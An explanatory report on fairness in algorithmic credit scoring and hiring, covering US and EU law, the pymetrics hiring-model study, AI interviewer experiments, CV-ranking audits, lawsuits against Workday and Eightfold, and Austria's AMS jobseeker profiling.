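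The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. It keeps the ban on intentionally treating applicants differently because of race or sex. Mortgages also remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 to cover disparate impact. The change therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race for these products, so unequal results are hard to detect.

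Opponents of the rule have filed two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington in May. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are companies that test lending models for discrimination and so have a commercial interest in the outcome. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will run until 12 January 2027. According to the blog, the dispute is likely to reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the Bureau. A second case began in Massachusetts on 29 October, as announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) on behalf of NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs. This case also challenges new limits on lending programmes designed for disadvantaged groups.

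If the Bureau wins, lenders will have less legal reason to look for an equally accurate but less unequal model. They might still adopt one to find good customers their rivals overlook, but the prices Johnson and colleagues found at the 660 line suggest that competition can be slow to push them to do so.

### Scores as decisions in Europe

European law has concentrated more on who makes the decision. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. Exceptions apply, for instance if the person explicitly consents or a contract requires it, but even then the person can usually ask for a human review.

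In Germany, a person who had been refused a loan asked the credit bureau SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA outlined the method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that its customers made the decisions, much as SafeRent later argued about landlords in Massachusetts. On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument, ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise applicants could be left without an explanation, because the bank would not know how the bureau had calculated the score and the bureau would claim to have made no decision.

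The reach of the SCHUFA judgment depends on how lenders use the score. The German court that referred the case had said that banks almost always refused a consumer loan to an applicant with a low score. If a bank's staff actually weigh the score against other information, the judgment may not apply. Lenders can therefore respond by giving loan officers more influence, which might help an applicant with a good explanation for a missed payment. The American evidence on pandemic loans gives reason to doubt that this would help everyone.

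The EU's AI Act classes AI used to assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect financial fraud. The high-risk list also includes AI used in hiring, in decisions on public benefits, and in pricing life and health insurance, but not car insurance. Companies that develop high-risk systems must check their data for bias, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible. The Act does not set a maximum gap between groups in approval rates or prices, although separate EU laws restrict indirect discrimination by race and sex.

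These obligations were due to apply from August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new starting date for credit scoring and the other listed uses as 2 December 2027. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

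The amendments also give companies a broader legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A European lender may therefore find it easier to check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently, while an American car lender usually has to guess its customers' race from their names and addresses.

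## One hiring-test vendor and 4 million job applications

The EU's AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk, like credit scoring, but outsiders can rarely examine how it treats people because employers don't publish whom they turn away and vendors usually keep their data private. One vendor, pymetrics, shared data with researchers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, mostly companies with revenue of at least $5 billion a year. Under its agreement with the researchers, pymetrics could have confidential information removed from the paper but could not veto the findings.

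When one lender refuses someone, the next lender often has the same credit report. The researchers asked whether jobseekers face a similar problem when many employers buy their screening from one company, a situation they call an algorithmic monoculture.

### From games to a recommendation

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and planning. One game, which involves popping balloons, measures how much risk a person will take. Nobody wins or loses these games. Each game produces between one and ten measurements, according to *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019).

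Pymetrics based the model for each job on the employer's current staff. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues audited the process in 2020 and describe it in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). The employer typically picked 50 to 100 people who did the job well, and these employees played the games. A pymetrics data scientist then fitted a model that separated their results from those of other players in pymetrics' database. Applicants who played like the chosen employees got high scores.

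Suppose 35 of a bank's 50 best analysts play the balloon game cautiously, while only half of the comparison group do. The model will probably count caution in an applicant's favour. But caution may not make anyone a better analyst. The bank may simply have hired many people from similar backgrounds who tend to play cautiously. Comparing the two groups can't show whether caution helps, because the comparison group is made up of other players, not the bank's weaker analysts.

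Each model gave applicants a score between 0 and 1. Bommasani and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as "recommended" and scores below 0.5 as "not recommended", as pymetrics advised. On average, a position's model recommended 58.2 percent of applicants. Some employers used finer divisions, such as an extra "highly recommended" tier.

The researchers treated "not recommended" as a rejection, although they could not see whom the employers interviewed or hired. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, far more than a recruiter could read carefully, so most people below the cut-off probably got no further, though a few may have. The paper cites earlier research on jobs with fewer applicants, in which recruiters shortlisted people from the bottom half of a ranking 18 to 31 percent of the time.

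### How a passing total hid 82 failing positions

American guidance on hiring discrimination relies on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the gap is too large to be chance. Over the whole period, pymetrics recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore

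52.5 ÷ 58.3 = 0.90

which passes. The ratios for Asian and Hispanic applicants were 0.91 and 0.97.

But these totals mix together jobs at 156 employers, and an invented example shows what they can hide. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 600 of 1,000 | 420 of 1,000 | 0.70 |
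| Warehouse job | 1,200 of 2,000 | 1,200 of 2,000 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 1,800 of 3,000 | 1,620 of 3,000 | 0.90 |

The vendor can truthfully report a ratio of 0.90, but the equal treatment of warehouse applicants doesn't help the Black applicants for the finance job.

The American guidelines look at each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues did the same. They tested positions with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race, which left 772 positions for the test of Black applicants' results. A position failed if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. For significance they calculated

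z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. By the usual standard, a gap is significant if z is at least 1.96. For the finance job, z is about 8. With only 50 applicants in each group and the same rates, it would be 1.8, and the job would not fail.

When researchers test hundreds of positions, some will reach 1.96 by luck. The paper's main figures therefore use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter standard so that no more than about 5 percent of the failures should be false alarms. With the correction, 82 of the 772 positions, or 10.62 percent, failed for Black applicants. Without it, 136 did, or 17.6 percent. (The correction may be slightly too lenient here. The comparison is always with whichever group did best in that position,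 and a group can come out on top partly by luck.)

The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87 percent of all their applications, a figure that also uses the correction. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, gives this percentage as a share of applicants, but the share of Black applicants who applied to at least one failing position was higher, at 30.70 percent.

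Black applicants would have received 11,513 more recommendations, equal to about 7 percent of their applications, if the 82 models had recommended them at the same rate as the most-selected group. So neither of the earlier figures means that a quarter of Black applicants lost a recommendation. Within the failing positions, however, the gap was about 29 percentage points.

For Asian applicants, 5.32 percent of positions failed, and 14.74 percent of their applications went to those positions. The number of lost recommendations was larger, at 29,320, because many more Asian people applied. Only four positions failed for White applicants. Stanford HAI's example of the problem is a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs, so the two biases cancel out. The small number of positions that failed for White applicants suggests that dilution mattered more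 than cancellation, as in the invented example, where most applications were for a job with no gap.

Among positions with a known occupation, 8 of 48 in computing and mathematics failed for Black applicants, compared with 2 of 64 in sales. Very few positions failed for women or men as a whole.

### Why the company's own tests missed this

*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, quotes a promise in company documents that all models were "proactively de-biased before they are deployed for selection purposes". Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on past players who had stated their race and gender, typically more than 10,000 of them. If the impact ratio for any racial or gender group was below 0.8, the data scientist looked for a different combination of measurements. If no combination passed, pymetrics dropped the model.

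Wilson and colleagues found that the code did what the company claimed. They tried to get it to approve a biased model by feeding it doctored employee data, and failed. The audit was not fully independent, since pymetrics paid for it and four of the published paper's eight authors worked there, though the company paid in advance and could not change the results. The auditors also agreed not to examine combinations of race and gender. Bommasani and colleagues later found that 44 percent of Black women's applications went to positions that failed for Black women. This figure is higher partly because the test compares each group with the best of a larger number of groups.

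The 2020 audit identified a likely reason for the later failures: the test group may not resemble the people who apply for a particular job. Suppose a model rewards quick decisions and passes the test because half of the Black players and half of the White players in the test group decide quickly. If 60 percent of the White applicants for a job decide quickly but only 42 percent of the Black applicants do, the impact ratio for that job is 0.70.

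The company told the auditors that it also checked its models on real applicants and replaced any models that failed. The auditors did not examine those checks. Either the checks missed many positions with failing models or they came too late for many applicants. Bommasani and colleagues don't report how many of the failing models pymetrics eventually withdrew.

They also don't know why the groups' results differed. In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Q&A*, Bana guessed that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, and added that the employees the models imitate may not be a diverse group. She mentioned the balloon game, because a person near the poverty line may see risk very differently from someone who has never missed a meal. If she is right, the test resembles the credit scores that car insurers use, which may partly measure a lack of savings. But she stressed that the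 study contains no causal evidence.

### Audits that still pool the jobs

Before this study, researchers at pymetrics had published their own analysis, which also combined all the positions and found no gaps large enough to prompt scrutiny. The audits that New York City has required since 2023 under a law on automated hiring tools combine positions too. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers 2022, the last year of the study. It reports impact ratios of 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, and a verdict of "pass".

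The overall figures have since improved for Black applicants. In the audit of 2024 data, which accompanies pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, they had the highest selection rate of any large group, at 59.0 percent. The ratio for Asian applicants was 0.914, almost the same as before. Individual positions could still be failing without either audit showing it.

According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's guidance appears to call for auditors to merge data from all of a vendor's clients. An employer could then publish a passing audit for a test that would fail if audited on that employer's data alone. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

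### When every employer says no

Systemic rejection means that a person is rejected from every position they apply for. Suppose two employers consider the same 100 applicants and each rejects 40. If their decisions are unrelated, about 16 people will be rejected by both and 84 will get at least one recommendation. If both employers use the same model, the same 40 people are rejected by both and only 60 get a recommendation. There are 80 rejections either way, but in the second case they fall on fewer people.

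Few people applied to two employers that used the same model, although 42 models served more than one employer. More often, applications were linked because pymetrics stored a person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so a bad performance counted in later applications for most of a year. Different models could still produce different recommendations from the same results, but many of them seem to have given high scores for similar things.

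Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4 percent, or about 21, were not recommended for any of them. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it comes from a much larger group: of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10 percent, or roughly 3,600, got no recommendation.

Bommasani and colleagues compared these rates with what independent decisions would produce. For their baseline, they kept each position's actual rejection rate but assumed a different, randomly chosen applicant at each one, then calculated how often all of them would be rejected. As a rough approximation, if every position rejects 42 percent of applicants, the chance of four rejections in a row is 0.42⁴, or about 3 percent, and the chance of ten is about 0.02 percent. Even if every position rejected half of its applicants, the chances would be about 6 percent and 0.1 percent.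 The observed rates exceeded the paper's baseline for every number of applications, by far more than chance could explain.

Ten recruiters who judged the same people separately and carefully, however, would also agree more often than expected by chance, because some people are better suited to most of the jobs they apply for. The excess agreement therefore shows that the decisions were related, but not that shared software was the cause.

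Another problem is that people who find a job usually stop applying. Those who applied to four or ten positions may therefore include an unusually large share of people whom the models kept rejecting, which would raise the observed rates.

### A comparison with invented applicants

To see what happens without a shared vendor, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters. Between October 2019 and April 2021, the economists sent 83,000 applications from made-up people to 108 large American companies and recorded which led to a callback. The reanalysis treated applications with the same name and personal characteristics as coming from one person.

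| Applications per person | No callbacks, if decisions were independent | No callbacks, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 8 | 11.1% | 12.8% |
| 12 | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 1.5% |

The made-up applicants were more likely to fail in all four applications than the people pymetrics screened, because a callback is harder to get than a recommendation. But they failed in all four no more often than independent decisions would predict, apart from small differences that chance can explain. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of such failures in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to screening by a single vendor.

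The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed the CVs to be equally appealing. Real applicants have lasting differences in skill and experience, which are a large part of why separate employers would agree about them. Without those differences, employers' decisions will be nearly independent even if employers would usually agree about real applicants. The experiment also covered only entry-level jobs, and some of the companies probably used screening software too.

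A fairer test would have the same group of real applicants assessed both by pymetrics and by several employers with nothing in common, but nobody has done this.

### Running the same people through 495 models

At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of 1,000 applicants through 495 of its models and produced results for 939 of the applicants. Even the least successful of these got recommendations from 52 models, or about 11 percent.

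The models therefore did not rank everyone on a single scale with a group at the bottom whom no employer would want. This supports Chorev's doubts about one overall ranking.

The researchers also simulated a more realistic search than one in which each person applies for 495 jobs. They limited each person to models linked to those the person had actually faced, counting two models as linked if at least one other applicant had faced both. This left an average of 145 models per person, from which the researchers drew jobs at random. Each person had to apply for 25 jobs before the share with no recommendation fell below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

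The simulation is better evidence than the real application records because it gives everyone the same number of applications, so the results aren't skewed by successful applicants dropping out. It still can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from real differences between applicants.

The 0.1 percent is also an average. If the least successful person applied for jobs screened by 25 of the 495 models, chosen at random, they would still have about a 6 percent chance of being rejected by all 25. Only 19 of the 3.4 million people in the data applied to 20 or more positions with the vendor's clients.

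### What the data leave out

About 62 percent of applicants did not identify themselves as Asian, Black, Hispanic or White. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the problem, because many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. The number of affected people is almost certainly higher than their count. The percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race differ from those who don't.

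More than half of applicants did not give a country. Of all applicants, only 16 percent said they lived in the United States, and the most common city was London. American employment law may not cover some of the failing positions, though an unequal test can hurt applicants in any country.

The study also did not measure how well anyone did the job. Under American law, a failing impact ratio is a reason to investigate, not proof of illegal discrimination, because an employer may be able to defend a test that selects good workers. Wilson and colleagues did not check whether the games predict performance. They urged pymetrics to publish its own evidence, which the company had shown them in confidence.

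Whether pymetrics widened racial gaps in hiring depends on what employers would have done without it. The games leave out names, schools and career gaps, which a recruiter sees on a CV. In the experiment with made-up applicants, about 7 percent of positions showed discrimination against people with distinctively Black names, according to Bommasani and colleagues. That figure can't be compared directly with the 10.62 percent at pymetrics, because the experiment compared equally qualified applicants and the pymetrics data do not.

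The data end in December 2022, before employers began using today's language models to read CVs and conduct interviews. Those tools may fail in other ways. HR Dive notes that a group of jobseekers is suing another vendor, Workday, over alleged discrimination.

In her interview with Smith, Bana advises employers to let a random sample of applicants past the software and see how they fare. An employer who did this would make some bad hires, much as Kenyan lenders lost money on small first loans, but would learn whether the people its test rejects could have done the work.

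## Experiments with algorithmic hiring and AI interviewers

If employers let a random sample of applicants past the software, as Bana suggests, they would interview many unsuitable people. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, examined a more selective approach, in which the software gives extra points to applicants unlike those the employer has interviewed before.

### A bonus for unfamiliar applicants

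Their data came from a Fortune 500 company that received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants based on their CVs, and only one interview in ten led to a hire.

Li and colleagues built two models from the applications of 2016 and 2017. Both predict whether an applicant would receive and accept a job offer if interviewed. The first picks the applicants with the best predictions. The second adds a bonus for applicants with characteristics that are rare in its data, because the company learns more from interviewing them than from interviewing applicants of a familiar kind. Computer scientists call the first approach exploitation and the second exploration.

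An invented example shows the arithmetic. A company has interviewed 900 people from group L and hired 12 percent of them, and 100 people from group M and hired 8 percent. The model knows only an applicant's group, recorded as 0 for L and 1 for M, so the average in the data is 0.1. For a single characteristic x with average x̄, the researchers' formula comes down to

bonus = 1.96 × |x − x̄| ÷ √V

where V is the sum of (x − x̄)² over everyone interviewed so far. Here V is 900 × 0.1² + 100 × 0.9² = 90.

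| | Predicted chance of being hired | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group L | 12% | 2.1 points | 14.1 |
| Group M | 8% | 18.6 points | 26.6 |

The first model would choose group L every time, so it would never gather the data needed to tell whether group M was really weaker or had just been unlucky. Chance could explain the result, since a group with a true rate of 12 percent would produce 8 or fewer hires in 100 interviews about one time in seven. The second model chooses group M.

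Suppose the company then interviews 500 more people from group M. The bonuses are now 4.1 points for L and 6.2 for M. If the company still hires 8 percent of group M, the group's score is 14.2, below group L's 16.1, and the software goes back to choosing L. If the company hires 15 percent, group M scores 21.2 and would rank above L even without the bonuses.

The real model used many characteristics, including education and work history, so an applicant with an unusual degree could get a bonus too. It had no diversity target. Li and colleagues ran both models on the applications from 2018 and 2019, choosing as many people as the recruiters had:

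| | Recruiters | Prediction only | Prediction plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those chosen | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share who would be hired if interviewed | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13 percent of applicants. The ordinary model gave them less than half the share of interviews that the recruiters did, while the exploring model gave them more than double. Both models started from the same records, so the data alone did not determine whether that share would rise or fall. The exploration bonus led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews, at least over these 16 months. The bonus should shrink as the model learns, and the extra diversity would last only if the unfamiliar applicants turned out to be good.

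### Would the company really have hired them?

The company never used the models to select applicants, and it had no interview results for many of those the models would have selected. Li and colleagues therefore estimated hire rates from similar applicants whom the recruiters had interviewed. This method works only if the recruiters couldn't see signs of quality that were missing from the data.

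The company assigned CVs to its screeners at random, so the picks of strict and generous screeners can be compared. If screeners could spot hidden talent, the strictest ones should have picked the people who did best in interviews, but both groups' picks did about equally well. A second comparison covers only people who had an interview, so it doesn't rely on estimated outcomes. Where the ordinary model and the recruiters disagreed about these people, the company hired 17 to 20 percent of those the model rated higher and 5 to 8 percent of those the recruiters rated higher.

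A more serious problem is that "quality" here means only that the company decided to hire the person. If its interviewers favour people who resemble them, a model can raise the hire rate by sending them more such people. Only 296 people in the older data had performance ratings, too few to train a model on. In the small sample with ratings or promotion records, people the models scored higher tended to do better on those measures, while people the recruiters preferred did not, but this evidence is weak.

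Giving someone a bonus partly because of their race could also count as disparate treatment under American law. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share of its picks fell from 24 to 14 percent, still above their share of the recruiters' picks. The Asian share rose from 43 to 63 percent and the White share fell from 33 to 23 percent. Asian applicants had received smaller bonuses because being Asian was common in the applicant pool. With race removed, the model rated them as more unusual because of their less common schools and jobs.

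### An AI interviewer in the Philippines

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company, PSG Global Solutions, to change the hiring process for real applicants. The company hires customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European clients, in jobs that pay about $280 to $435 a month. Between March and June 2025 it received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible for the experiment.

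A random draw sent 40,103 applications to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter. The other 13,396 applicants could choose between the two. The agent, Anna, told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics in 10 to 20 minutes. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a human recruiter always decided whether to make an offer.

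| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more job offers (a 12 percent increase), ten more people starting work (18 percent) and eight more still employed a month later (17 percent). All three increases are very unlikely to be due to chance.

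The AI interviews got more people into jobs, and about 82 percent of those who started work in each group stayed at least a month. The extra recruits therefore stayed as long as the others. The revised version, *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), adds that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI gathered more useful information. It covered at least ten topics in half of its interviews, compared with a quarter of those by recruiters, who more often ended a conversation early. Recruiters also rated the AI's interviews slightly higher than their own, at 2.01 compared with 1.90 on a three-point scale. But when the AI had done the interview, they gave it less weight in their decisions and gave the language test more.

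Some of the effect could instead come from separating interviewing from judging, which an employer could do without AI. Recruiters judged the interviews they conducted themselves, but after an AI interview they judged a conversation they had not taken part in. The AI could also call applicants as soon as they were available, and speed matters when applicants are talking to several call centres at once.

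Recruiters at this company had a steady supply of openings and judged each applicant against a fixed standard. An employer with a fixed number of jobs could make offers to ten more applicants only by turning down ten others. Jabarian cautions in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that today's voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured jobs best. After the study ended, he took an unpaid advisory post at PSG, which had supplied the data but had no role in the analysis.

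### Who gains from an AI interview

In a survey, 3.30 percent of applicants assigned to the AI reported gender discrimination by the interviewer, compared with 5.98 percent of those assigned to a recruiter. The difference is statistically significant, but only 22 people in the recruiter group reported such discrimination, and just 14 percent of the applicants who received the survey completed it. The survey question also measured only applicants' perceptions, so the result doesn't show whether women or men got more of the extra offers.

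In 5 percent of the AI interviews, the applicant refused to continue talking to an AI, and in 7 percent the system failed. The average gain in offers already includes such failures, but applicants with poor phone connections or strong accents could plausibly be at a disadvantage.

Among applicants who made a choice, 78 percent picked the AI. Their average reasoning score was 47.5 out of 100, compared with 49.8 for those who picked a recruiter, and they also did slightly worse on the language test. An employer could start using the choice itself to judge applicants. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model of how this would affect applicants, which Jabarian and Reshidi based on the same experiment. In the model, if the employer ignores the choice, applicants gain from picking the interview that suits them. If the employer uses the choice to judge them, strong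 applicants gain and weak ones do worse than under random assignment.

That would be a fairly pure case of a new classification. A good applicant who chose the AI interviewer because it could call that evening would share a category with people who, on average, scored two points lower on a test. The recruiters in the experiment had the test results, so they did not need to guess from that choice how good an applicant was.

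The type of evaluator can also affect who applies. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human-AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, found that the prospect of AI evaluation deterred some people, but that competitive women were resilient to it. A company that compares only its applicants' success rates will not detect this effect.

### How audits of CV-ranking models can conflict

Language models can also rank CVs to help decide who gets an interview. Older CV software already used some odd criteria. Li and colleagues mention an audit of one model that gave the most favour to two items, the name Jared and having played lacrosse at school.

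An auditor can test whether a name changes the result by putting different names on identical CVs. The auditor can also keep the name and change the qualifications to see what the model rewards or penalises. To test whether a model favours its own writing, the auditor can give it two CVs with the same facts, one written by a person and one by the model.

These tests can point in opposite directions even for a single model. Suppose a model scores CVs out of 100, with the following invented effects:

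| What the audit changes | Effect on the score | Women affected | Men affected | Effect on women's average relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman's name replaces a man's | +2 | 100% | 0% | +2 |
| A two-year career gap | −10 | 40% | 10% | −3 |
| The same model wrote the text | +5 | 30% | 50% | −1 |
| All three together | | | | −2 |

The average woman in this pool scores two points lower than the average man, because women more often have career gaps and less often used that model to write their CVs. An auditor who swapped the names would correctly find that a woman's name raises the score, but would be wrong to conclude that the software helps women.

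The format of the test also affects how large a bias appears. A two-point advantage may change few decisions when the model scores CVs one at a time and the employer invites everyone above 60. If the auditor instead asks the model to choose between two otherwise identical CVs, the same two points could decide every case.

Favouritism toward a model's own text is particularly hard to separate from good writing. One test is to have two models rewrite the same CV and have both judge the results. If both rank the first model's version higher, it may simply be better written, but better writing can't explain why each model would rank its own version higher. In that case, applicants would improve their chances by guessing which model the employer uses, which has nothing to do with the job.

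Audits of real applicants capture all these effects at once but cannot easily separate them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes an audit by Galdón-Clavell that covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies in a semi-automated public-employment system from 2017 to 2022. The audit found parity overall, but differences by salary, by age and among people who belonged to more than one group.

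### The case against Workday

Applicants seldom have the data for any of these tests. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a group of applicants is challenging screening software used by many employers. The plaintiffs accuse Workday, which sells human-resources software to more than 11,500 organisations, of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

The court has not yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. In May 2025 it gave preliminary approval to a collective age-discrimination claim, which more than 15,000 people have since joined. In June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law go ahead (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that Workday's headquarters in the state were a sufficient basis for those claims.

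The parties now dispute whether the applicants may sue as a group. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse the nationwide classes the plaintiffs want and to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

Workday argues that it "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. SafeRent and SCHUFA had made similar arguments about their scores. Workday also argues that customers enable and configure the features themselves, and that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This last point is weak because applicants get rejections and silence from all kinds of employers. Comparing rejection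 rates would be more informative.

The argument about configuration is stronger, because if results vary from job to job, as they did at pymetrics, it is hard to decide millions of applications in one case. But the same variation makes the problem nearly impossible for a single applicant to detect, since an impact ratio cannot be calculated from one rejection.

If the judge approves the classes, applicants could pool their evidence, and Workday would have a strong reason to check how its tools work for each customer. If she refuses, many people would have to sue separately over jobs that may not be worth the legal costs. Private lawsuits may become more important because the federal government is losing interest in such cases. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, describes a June 2026 federal memo arguing that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII, the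 main federal law against employment discrimination.

### Are Eightfold's scores consumer reports?

Mills explains that *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* tests whether a vendor's AI scores of job applicants fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law that governs credit reports. The case does not depend on proving discrimination. The question was still open in October 2026.

The Act requires an employer to get an applicant's written permission before obtaining a consumer report, and to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. The applicant can then dispute mistakes. If the same rules applied to Eightfold's scores, applicants could find errors in their files, such as a wrong job title or a missing degree, while the employer was still deciding. At present, applicants may not know that a score exists.

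The Act would do less for someone whose file is accurate but whose score is low. It does not require a score to predict good work or to treat groups equally, and a prediction is harder to dispute than a wrong date. A correction may also come too late to save the job, as Kiviat found with credit reports.

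## Austria's scoring of jobseekers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, was more open than most vendors of hiring software. When asked, it released the weights of a model that predicted which unemployed people would find work. The AMS wanted to use these predictions to decide what kind of help each person received, a practice called profiling. Advisers tried the model from the end of 2018, but a data protection ban stopped the national launch planned for January 2021. The case therefore can't show how the scores affected anyone's life chances. However, the published documents let readers trace a score from a person's records to the help they would have received.

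### Two predictions and three groups

The AMS began developing the new strategy in 2015. Unemployment had risen sharply after the 2009 crisis, and long-term joblessness stayed high even when the economy recovered. Managers also thought their programmes were achieving too little for the money, according to *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2022), a study by the Austrian research institute WIFO.

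The research company Synthesis Forschung built the model, usually called AMAS or the AMS algorithm. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, describe its two predictions. The short-term prediction is a person's chance of working for at least 90 days, without a subsidy, in the next seven months. The long-term prediction is their chance of working for at least 180 days in the next two years. Two thresholds then sort people into groups:

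| Group | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | Short-term chance above 66% | Help with job search, but no wage subsidies and few courses |
| Middle | Everyone else | Nearly all programmes, and the most contact with advisers |
| Low | Long-term chance below 25% | Mainly counselling from outside organisations |

The AMS hoped that the outside counselling would get about as many people into work as its usual programmes, for much less money. In 2020 it spent about €3,000 per person on training, €4,450 on wage subsidies and between €7,800 and €9,200 on temporary jobs in non-profit projects. Advisers were to have the final say, and people in existing priority groups would have kept their access to programmes whatever their score. Eppel and colleagues note that other countries mostly use profiling to identify people at high risk early, so Austria's focus on the middle group was unusual.

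The model used a person's sex, age, citizenship, education, health, care duties, type of occupation and local labour market. It also used their record of work, unemployment and AMS programmes over the past four years, and how long they had been unemployed this time. It grouped all of this information into broad categories. The software then looked up earlier jobseekers with the same combination of categories. If 25 out of 50 of them had met the target, it gave a new jobseeker with that combination a 50 percent chance of meeting it.

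There were 81,000 possible combinations, and the AMS had no past cases for about 49,000 of them. (The categories actually multiply out to 108,000. The total comes to 81,000 only because the model counted care duties for women and ignored them for men.)

### The same record with and without care duties

The documentation also contains a logistic regression, the technique behind many credit scores. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, explain that it is a simplified representation of the look-up procedure. To use it, one adds up a person's coefficients to get a total x, and their short-term chance is then

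1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

These are some of the coefficients for people with a complete four-year record who have just become unemployed:

| Characteristic | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Starting value, for everyone | +0.10 |
| Female | −0.14 |
| Care duties (women only) | −0.15 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 |
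| Apprenticeship or vocational school | +0.28 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Registered as unemployed in one of the past four years | +0.65 |

Suppose Jakob and Eva are both Austrian, 35 years old and looking after a small child. Both finished an apprenticeship, do service work and live in an area with plenty of jobs. Both have worked for most of the past four years, with one short spell of unemployment. Jakob's total is 0.10 − 0.13 + 0.28 + 0.65 = 0.90, which gives him a 71 percent chance. Eva's total is 0.90 − 0.14 − 0.15 = 0.61, which gives her a 65 percent chance.

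Jakob goes into the high group and Eva into the middle one. Without the child, her chance would be 68 percent and she would also go into the high group. Jakob's score is the same with or without a child.

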